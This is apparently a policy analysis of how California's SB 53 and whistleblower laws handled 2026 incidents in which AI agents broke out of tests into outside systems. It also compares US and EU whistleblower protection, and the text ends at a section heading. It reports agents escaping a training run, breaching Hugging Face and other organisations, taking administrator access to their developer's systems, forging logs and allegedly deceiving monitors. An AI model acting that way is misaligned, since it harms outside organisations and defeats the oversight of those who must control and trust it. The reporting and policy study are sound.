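Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the officials say little about the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, said the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

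Snow didn't say which condition OpenAI's case had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan mentioned the 50 victims and the billion dollars in damage. Neither brought up deception, though the agency may have considered it in private. The hearing took place before METR's report came out.

A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the agency's position, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true and sensible, since California's emergency officials don't need to hear that someone stole an AI company's customer list, but it's a weak answer here because it's hard to think of cyber incidents more closely tied to frontier AI. Snow himself had told the hearing that the summer's incidents were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into outsiders' live systems on their own.

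OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, wouldn't say how the company classified the event. He said "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and offered to come back to the question once OpenAI finished its investigation. Snow said his agency was still evaluating the thresholds and had begun briefing developers on their duties.

Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53. She is probably right about the Hugging Face attack, because the law requires little detail. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses which incidents to disclose.

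### Would the EU have required a report?

The attack probably wasn't a serious incident under the EU AI Act's definition. It didn't kill anyone or damage anyone's health. Hugging Face reported no effect on its other public models and datasets, so even if the platform counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption was hardly irreversible. Investigating and repairing the damage must have cost money, but that probably doesn't count as serious harm to property.

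The Act's category for fundamental rights comes closest to applying, because EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right. If the agents had copied thousands of users' private files, the provider might have had to report the break-ins. But they involved five datasets connected to hacking tests, so the argument for having to report them is weak. The Act also generally doesn't apply to testing before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased model did most of the work in the break-ins.

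However, a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would probably have had to report the break-ins, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt and the model is unreleased. The Code's examples concern the theft or escape of a model's weights, and nothing published suggests that these agents copied theirs. But when a model breaks out of its developer's network and into another company's, that would seem to be a serious breach involving it.

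### How long disclosure took

Since Cal OES didn't ask for a report, the companies decided when to disclose the break-ins. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 logs from its own tests, and it found three cases in which its model, Claude, had got into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that an outside partner running the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake. Claude had been told it was offline, and the three organisations had names much like the invented ones in the test. Anthropic halted the tests and told the organisations. On 30 July, it publicly disclosed the breaches, which dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

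SB 53 fits Anthropic's case even less well than OpenAI's. Anthropic says Claude used a connection that someone had left open and didn't break out of anything. Guru also said that one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model, and developers have to report only incidents that involve frontier models. A company might therefore have to report a break-in by its most powerful model but not the same break-in by a less powerful one.

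Other cases have come out since. Meta has disclosed one, and AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that Google's AI also got into other companies' systems during tests. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the SEC and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Associated Press reported that those visits took place in the summer.

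The table separates the dates that matter for a reporting deadline.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | By 16 July, through its own detection | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude at three organisations | From April | Late July, after OpenAI's announcement | After Anthropic's review | 30 July |
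| OpenAI agents on a German website | May | Not stated | Not stated | September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI agents on SEC and Census Bureau websites | Summer | During a later review | Not stated | Late September |
| OpenAI agent that escaped during a training run | 20 September | Within minutes | Not stated | Late September |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives 20 July as the date the company realised what had happened. If that date is right, OpenAI told the public the next day. California's deadline would have allowed it to wait until 4 August, so a duty to report would not have brought the news any sooner.

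An earlier report might have done more good. Mission Local reported that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Snow told the hearing that the company had seen similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack and hadn't managed to fix it. If OpenAI had been required to report those near misses, an official might have asked in June whether the test environment was secure. SB 53 didn't require a report, because nobody had been hurt and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone.

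In most of these cases, much of the delay came before the event was discovered, and a deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten that. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). It was searching about 50 petabytes of training and testing records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expected the work could take months because it had to reconstruct events month by month. If the reviewers discover a May incident in December and report it within 15 days, the report is on time.

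Faster detection helps only if someone acts on it. According to IBTimes UK's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped on 20 September, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

AI firms have also often disclosed break-ins weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". Under SB 53, by contrast, a company first has to decide that an event is significant. But the framework is only a promise, and two months later California's complaint said that OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public, although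 it had told the state about more than 80. Many of the others may have been minor, since losing control of an agent doesn't mean that the agent attacked anyone, but outsiders can't tell.

### The state's investigation

California has had to seek the missing information through the courts and its investigators. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI soon afterwards. In his press release about the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he in effect appealed for whistleblowers by asking anyone with information about the incident or similar ones to contact his office.

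The subpoenas seem to have produced little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, says OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to, the Associated Press reported.

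The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and doesn't mention SB 53. The state wants a court order making OpenAI test its models safely, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves. It also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This wording is very close to SB 53's deception category, so if the attorney general proves the allegation, Cal OES will find it harder to maintain that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold.

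The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI developers, and the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, want information from OpenAI about the attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. If each authority has to request the same facts separately, an early report that officials could share would save work for the authorities and OpenAI.

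### How to repair the law

Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He told Mission Local that the bill had "multiple state pathways" that could have applied, but the article doesn't list them. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but unfinished. Wiener was running for Congress partly on AI safety, so he had an interest in being proved right.

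The limits on the outside investigation of OpenAI support SB 1047's mandatory audits, whether or not his reading of the bill is right. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had handled the problem. An auditor with legal powers wouldn't have had to accept those terms. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local they didn't regret opposing SB 1047 in 2024, and Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate this.

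On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposes monitoring for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

This definition covers the Hugging Face attack but may be too narrow. The complaint says that swarms of agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI's definition would exclude those attacks because OpenAI isn't a third party, even though agents that control their developer's systems may be more dangerous than agents that read someone else's files.

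Some critics suspect OpenAI's motives for requesting more regulation. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, said the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. The worry is fair in general but seems overstated here, because SB 53 covers only companies that train models above a very high computing threshold. It would become more serious if the state lowered the threshold, an idea Guru raised at the August hearing. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, was wry about OpenAI's change of position but welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its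 release.

Arnold and Llerena want a much wider duty to report. Developers would report stolen weights and losses of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. OpenAI's attack, Anthropic's three breaches and the attack on OpenAI's own systems would all qualify, and nobody would have to prove deception first. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need the information in a report to know whether a model deceived its developer.

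The obvious objection is vagueness, since a company's lawyers can tell whether someone has died but may disagree about whether an agent's behaviour was unexpected. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency write detailed rules and change them as it learns, perhaps by no longer requiring reports of types of event it has come to understand well. They would also keep most reports light. The gravest incidents would require staged reports, while many others would require only periodic ones, which the law could let companies combine and anonymise. Officials would have the power to investigate further.

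To keep a wider duty from discouraging companies from looking for trouble, Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for their risk assessments.

In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and say California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious ones. They also consider how to sort incoming reports one of the main decisions in putting SB 53 into practice. Governor Newsom's November recommendations are broadly similar to the report's. Several people who worked on the report have since joined organisations with a stake in what must be reported, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

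A wider definition wouldn't have helped much in the days before 16 July. OpenAI says it learned about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, so it had nothing to report before then. Of these proposals, OpenAI's own request for compulsory monitoring deals with that problem most directly.

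## How well has the law protected whistleblowers in other industries?

When California's attorney general appealed for information about the Hugging Face attack, he was asking insiders to risk their jobs. American law has protected whistleblowers in nuclear power since 1978, in aviation since 2000 and at listed companies since 2002. All three laws now make retaliation easier to prove than in an ordinary employment case. But the government rules in favour of very few of the people who complain under these laws, though more of them settle.

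### What a whistleblower has to prove

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant tells her manager that a colleague signed off on valve inspections that never took place. Six weeks later, her employer fires her.

To win a retaliation claim, she first has to show that she made a protected disclosure. This means she must have reasonably believed that someone was breaking a rule the law covers, even if she was wrong about the inspections. Next, she has to show that the plant knew or suspected that she had made the report. Reporting anonymously helps protect her, but it also makes retaliation harder to prove. Finally, she has to show that the plant took an adverse action against her, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a threat, and that there was a causal link between the report and that action. If she proves all of this, the plant can still defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed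 her anyway.

The causal link is hard to prove because managers rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining, and the firing often has another possible explanation. Suppose the technician had also been late for work nine times that year. In many ordinary retaliation cases, she would have to prove that the plant would have kept her on if she hadn't made the report, and she could easily lose with that attendance record.

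Under the nuclear, aviation and listed-company laws, a dismissed whistleblower has to prove only that her report was a "contributing factor", meaning one reason among others. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, which is a higher standard than the usual civil test of "more likely than not". A plant that says it fired a technician for lateness might meet this standard by showing that it had fired other technicians who were late as often. It will struggle if several equally late technicians still work there. A dozen or so other federal whistleblower laws use the same test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024).

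She must take her complaint to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency, before she can go to court. OSHA's investigators check that the complaint meets the basic legal requirements, ask the employer for its side and let the employee reply, as Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* explains. Under these three laws, either side can then ask for a hearing before one of the department's judges, and appeal to a review board and then a federal appeals court.

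### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for clients of the bank UBS, and had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more supportive of their strategies. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and later recommended removing him despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS fired Murray in 2012. The bank says it was cutting thousands of jobs to save money.

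A jury awarded Murray $903,300, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", which the appeals court understood as something like hostility. In February 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It held that a company retaliates if it treats an employee worse because he blew the whistle, even if nobody there dislikes him. UBS had argued that without the requirement, innocent employers would be liable for ordinary staffing decisions. The Court replied that an employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision if the employee hadn't blown the whistle.

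Murray didn't get his money, because in February 2025 the same appeals court threw out the verdict again, over a different part of the judge's instructions. She had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority opinion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) held that the whistleblowing must actually have helped to cause the firing. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing affected the process, but it may not have been any part of the reason for the dismissal.

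The jurors had also found the instruction confusing. During their deliberations they asked who counted as "UBS", and whether that included someone who contributed to the decision only by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". The question was a good one because, in a round of job cuts, a whistleblower may lose his job simply because his manager no longer wants to defend him, and that sort of retaliation leaves very little evidence.

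Murray asked the Supreme Court to step in again, and his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) said that eight other federal appeals courts use the definition that the appeals court in his case had rejected. That court's majority had said that none of the cases he cited considered whether the phrase was suitable for a jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The appeals court's ruling also spared UBS $1.77 million in legal fees, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and sent the case back to the trial judge 13 years after UBS fired Murray. Murray's lawyer was disappointed but "no less dedicated" than when they first tried the case eight years earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025).

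### Telling the wrong person

The property company Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about possible breaches of securities law. He then sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. Dodd-Frank is more generous to whistleblowers than the 2002 law on listed companies because it lets them go directly to court and claim double their lost pay.

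The Supreme Court ruled against Somers in February 2018. Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), and Somers had reported only inside the company. The 2002 law does protect internal reports, but he hadn't used it. To do so, he would have had to complain to the Labor Department first, as Jackson & Campbell's *Court Reads Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Law Narrowly, Excludes Internal Whistleblower* notes. A lower court had feared that reading Dodd-Frank so literally would narrow its protection "to the point of absurdity".

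The ruling follows the statute's wording, but most employees who find a problem tell their boss first. If the boss fires them the next day, they lose the stronger protection before they have had any reason to hire a lawyer. The ruling also gives a well-advised employee a reason to go to the SEC before telling the company, so the company may lose the chance to fix the problem quickly.

### Three laws compared

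OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) lists the coverage, deadlines and remedies of the laws the agency enforces. The three discussed here have similar remedies but differ in how long employees have to complain and whether they can leave the Labor Department's process.

| | Nuclear power: Energy Reorganization Act | Aviation: AIR21 | Listed companies: Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|---|
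| Who is covered | Employees of plant operators and other NRC licensees, their contractors, the Energy Department's nuclear contractors, and both federal agencies | Employees of airlines and, since December 2020, of aircraft manufacturers, plus their contractors and suppliers | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors |
| Time to complain | 180 days | 90 days | 180 days (90 until 2010) |
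| Main remedies | Job back, lost pay, other losses, legal costs | The same | The same |
| Can the employee move the case to a federal trial court? | Yes, if there is no final decision after a year | No | Yes, if there is no final decision after 180 days |

None of the three provides for punitive damages, so an employer that loses mostly pays what the employee lost.

### The Millstone plant

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1992, he found that during refuelling the company was moving all the fuel from one reactor into its storage pool at once, which the plant's safety analysis didn't allow for as a routine practice. He spent more than a year trying to get the company to address the problem before he went to the NRC. Some NRC staff had known about the practice for years and done nothing. The story became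 a national scandal in March 1996, when it appeared on the cover of *Time*.

In 1993, the NRC had already fined Northeast Utilities $100,000 for harassing another engineer, Paul Blanch, who had reported faulty instruments. The fine was small for a company with three reactors on one site.

By April 1996, all three reactors were out of service. The NRC wouldn't let them restart until the company had fixed a long list of problems, including the way it treated employees who raised concerns, and it ordered the company to pay for independent monitors to check. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did. As with Cruise, losing permission to operate hurt the company far more than the earlier fine. The shutdown did little for Galatis, who left the industry.

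The Millstone case suggests that protection works better when the safety regulator treats retaliation as a safety problem. OSHA can order a company to give an employee her job back, but it doesn't have the power to keep a reactor shut when her coworkers are afraid to raise concerns.

Few nuclear workers use the law now. OSHA opened 31 cases under it in the 2018 fiscal year and 13 in 2023. The number may have fallen because plants have become better at listening to their staff, or because staff have given up on OSHA.

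### After the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators later found that some Boeing employees had raised safety concerns before the crashes. The aviation whistleblower law, known as AIR21, had been written for airlines and their contractors. Boeing employees could bring claims by arguing that Boeing did work for airlines, but their protection was less secure than that of an airline's own mechanics.

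In December 2020, Congress extended AIR21 to companies that design and build aircraft, and to their suppliers. It kept the 90-day deadline and still didn't let employees move their cases to a federal trial court. OSHA opened 67 AIR21 cases in the 2020 fiscal year and 64 in 2023, so the wider coverage hasn't led to a large increase in complaints.

John Barnett's case shows why the lack of a route to court matters. Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, filed an AIR21 complaint in 2017, which Boeing contested. OSHA sided with the company, and he appealed to a Labor Department judge. He died in March 2024, while he was still giving evidence and before any hearing. An employee of a listed company with a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint could have asked for a jury trial after 180 days, as Murray did.

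### Early results under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Supporters called its whistleblower section a revolution. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, tested that claim using more than 700 case files from the law's first three years.

Employees won 13 of the 361 whistleblower cases that OSHA decided, or 3.6%, according to The Employment Law Group. Employees who appealed to the Labor Department's judges won 6.5% of the time.

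Moberly found two main causes. The first was that officials put a great deal of effort into checking whether complainants qualified for protection. They asked whether the person had reported the right kind of misconduct to the right recipient, worked for the right kind of company, and met what was then a 90-day deadline. He told a House subcommittee that the judges found over 95% of cases failed at least one of these requirements as a matter of law, in testimony quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2008). The second was how OSHA decided whether the employee's report had led to the retaliation. When OSHA reached that question, employers won almost 90% of the time. Moberly concluded that the agency wasn't applying the employee-friendly test properly, according to Compliance Week.

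In 2010, Congress doubled the deadline to 180 days and made clear that the law covers subsidiaries of listed companies. Employees had been losing cases on both points.

They don't seem to have changed how often OSHA sides with employees. By the middle of 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 complaints under the act and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), so just over 2% of those decisions favored the employee. From fiscal year 2018 through 2023, OSHA upheld nine and dismissed 466, which is just under 2%.

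### What happens to complaints now

The next table adds up OSHA's figures for those six years. OSHA's statistics page still gave 2023 as its latest year in May 2026.

| Outcome at OSHA, fiscal years 2018–2023 | Nuclear power | Aviation | Listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding for the employee | 2 (1%) | 13 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settled | 43 (27%) | 81 (17%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 91 (57%) | 330 (68%) | 466 (58%) |
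| Moved to federal court | 6 (4%) | 0 | 89 (11%) |
| Withdrawn | 17 (11%) | 60 (12%) | 83 (10%) |
| Total | 159 | 484 | 803 |

If settlements count as successes, between a fifth and just over a quarter of these complaints succeeded. If only findings count, almost none did.

Settlements make the low rate of findings hard to interpret, because an employer that expects to lose has the most reason to settle. Suppose 100 people complain and 25 of them have good cases. If employers settle 23 of those and OSHA upholds the other two, only 2% of complainants win a finding, although everyone with a good case gets something. But the same figures could come from a system in which 60 people have good cases and OSHA wrongly dismisses 35 of them. The size of the settlements would help distinguish these possibilities, but OSHA's table doesn't include it. Some settlements may be worth years of salary and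 others little more than a job reference.

Weak claims also lower the win rate. Corporate defence lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity that employees rarely win at the Labor Department because their complaints are weak. The lawyers are probably partly right, since complaining to OSHA is free and doesn't require a lawyer, and people who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons may sincerely believe that a concern they once raised was to blame.

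However, weak evidence of retaliation can't explain Moberly's 95%. If a case fails because the employee told the wrong person or missed the deadline, nobody has decided whether the company retaliated. His finding is good evidence that the early law protected far fewer people than its supporters expected. His criticism of how OSHA judged the causal link is less well supported, because employers may already have settled the cases they were likely to lose.

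OSHA's table doesn't show what happened in the cases that employees took to federal court. These could include some of the strongest Sarbanes-Oxley claims, since a lawyer is unlikely to spend years on a hopeless one. The table also leaves out people who suffered retaliation but never complained, and those who kept quiet after seeing a colleague suffer it.

### Delays

The aviation and Sarbanes-Oxley laws give OSHA 60 days to investigate, and the nuclear law gives it 30. In September 2025, the average open case across all the agency's whistleblower laws was 151 days old, down from 187 a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's budget request for 2027. The department attributes the drop to special teams assigned to the oldest cases. Because these cases were still open, the average time to a decision could well be longer. An appeal to the department's judges adds more time.

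OSHA has also been losing investigators. According to Conn Maciel Carey, its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases rose to 3,352, from an average of 3,027 a year between 2018 and 2023. The budget request proposed moving 24 of the 25 whistleblower laws, including all three discussed here, and 38 of those staff to a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA would keep only the general law on workplace safety. The department argued that the other laws had slowed its workplace cases. It also conceded that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards or violations because they fear OSHA will take too long.

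### Careers afterwards

Even whistleblowers who win their claims may not recover their careers. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

That figure comes from the whistleblowers' own accounts, in scandals big enough to make the news. It leaves out people who quietly got a problem fixed and kept their jobs, so the risk for a typical employee is presumably lower. There was also no comparison group, and some people at a company with widespread fraud would have lost their jobs anyway. Even with these limitations, the figure is discouraging for anyone deciding whether to speak up.

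The usual remedies, reinstatement and back pay, help some whistleblowers more than others. An accountant who wins back pay can look for work at thousands of other firms, but a reactor engineer has only a few possible employers, whose managers may all know each other. If she gets her old job back, she has to work for the people she accused. Back pay compensates her for wages she has already lost, but if she can't find another job in the industry, most of her losses are still to come.

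### The EU's design

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, sets a single set of minimum rules across many fields, including financial services, transport safety, nuclear safety, product safety and data protection. American protection, by contrast, is spread over dozens of laws, each with its own deadline and list of covered employers. The Directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, trainees and shareholders, as well as colleagues who help them. Whistleblowers must have had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, and the report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields. Member states can extend protection further, and some do.

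Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to tell the person who made it what they are doing about it. Each country must also name authorities that people can report to outside the company. The Directive encourages people to report internally first, but it also protects those who go directly to the authority. These rules would probably have protected Somers whether he told his company or the regulator.

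Going public is riskier. The Directive protects people who go to the press or post online only in certain situations:

- they have already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the authority would expose them to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the problem, for example because it is colluding with the company.

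The nuclear technician could therefore go straight to a newspaper if she reasonably believed that a valve was about to fail and release radiation. If she had found only false paperwork from three years ago, she would normally have to report it to the authority and wait.

The Directive also treats the burden of proof differently. The technician has to show only that she made a report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court must then presume that the plant was retaliating, unless the plant proves that it had properly justified reasons. She doesn't need evidence that her report caused the harm, which would have helped Murray a great deal. But the American test is stricter on employers in one respect, because it requires clear and convincing evidence from them. The Directive leaves the standard of proof to national courts, some of which may accept a fairly ordinary explanation.

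Member states had until December 2021 to put the Directive into national law, and most were late. In March 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties for the delay, including €34 million from Germany.

In July 2024, the European Commission reviewed the national laws that implement the EU Whistleblower Directive. It found that every member state had adopted the main provisions, but several had got important parts wrong, including which breaches are covered, the conditions for protection and the measures against retaliation. Employees in those countries may have less protection than the Directive requires.

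That review compared texts, so it couldn't show whether whistleblowers keep their jobs. The Directive also requires a report on its practical effects by December 2025, but governments have to provide very little of the data needed for it. If they hold the figures centrally, they must provide the number of reports authorities receive, the number of investigations that follow and the amount of money recovered. They don't have to count retaliation claims or say who won, so Europe has no equivalent of OSHA's table.

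## What protects an AI company's employee who reports a safety problem?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. They help much less with AI, because a company can create a serious danger without doing anything illegal.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give a hypothetical example. A routine safety test shows that a company's newest model can, with a little coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. It is doubtful that the company has broken any law at this point, though a prosecutor might find something to charge after a disaster. If an employee confidentially sent the test results to a government agency and the company fired her,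 she might have had no legal remedy in mid-2025, when Bullock and Arnold were writing.

Some American workers already have wider protection. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if it breaks no law, and railroad workers can report hazardous conditions. Most AI staff had no similar protection, and some had signed contracts that discouraged them from speaking at all.

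### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Anyone who signed agreed never to criticise OpenAI, even using facts that were already public.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised after the press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms. Kokotajlo had a reporter's attention and an employer that cared about its reputation, which most people in his position couldn't count on. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law, so another AI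 company could still offer its staff a similar contract. A court might refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but few people would want to risk a lawsuit.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

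A month later, unnamed whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive any government whistleblower award. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

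OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and a promise not to retaliate. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also gave staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously. A company can change such promises at any time, and an employee may not be able to sue if it breaks one.

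A hotline also doesn't make managers act on the reports they receive. OpenAI employees warned executives that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but the executives dismissed their warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to a September 2026 New York Times article summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A firing in January 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify retaliation. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, see the case as part of a pattern that began with Kokotajlo, but concede that almost nobody can prove it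 was retaliation. Colleagues who are deciding whether to speak up can't tell which side is telling the truth either, and many will probably assume it was retaliation.

### California's two levels of protection

SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to California's Labor Code, starting at section 1107. The most detailed public analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), shows that the law protects two groups in different ways.

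Every employee gets the first level of protection. California already had a general law against punishing employees who report lawbreaking to the government or to a manager. SB 53 gave AI companies new legal duties, so the general law now also protects AI employees who report breaches of those duties. For example, they can tell the state that a large developer has ignored its own published safety framework or made materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company in Bullock and Arnold's example would be in legal trouble for misleading statements if it were a large frontier developer.

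Employees can also report that their company failed to report a critical safety incident. This helps enforce the incident deadlines, since Cal OES has no other obvious way to learn of an incident that a company keeps to itself. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law, and is protected even if that belief is wrong. For example, an OpenAI engineer who had seen the agents' forged logs after the Hugging Face attack and thought the company had missed its 15-day deadline would have had a good claim to protection, even though Cal OES had said the attack didn't meet the threshold.

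The second level covers dangers that break no law, but it applies only to "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks the phrase probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read it much more broadly or narrowly. Someone who guards the company's servers is arguably addressing the risk that thieves will steal a model's weights, so on a broad reading the whole security department might qualify. On a narrow reading, only the few people who work on catastrophic risks would.

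A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which under SB 53 means more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people seems not to count, and that no other state's law on reporting dangers has a similar threshold. The reasonable-cause standard makes this requirement a little easier to meet, because an employee doesn't have to prove her estimate. But an engineer who suspects that a model could help someone poison a water supply has no good way to calculate whether it would harm 30 people or 300, even though her job may depend on that number.

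### Where a report can go

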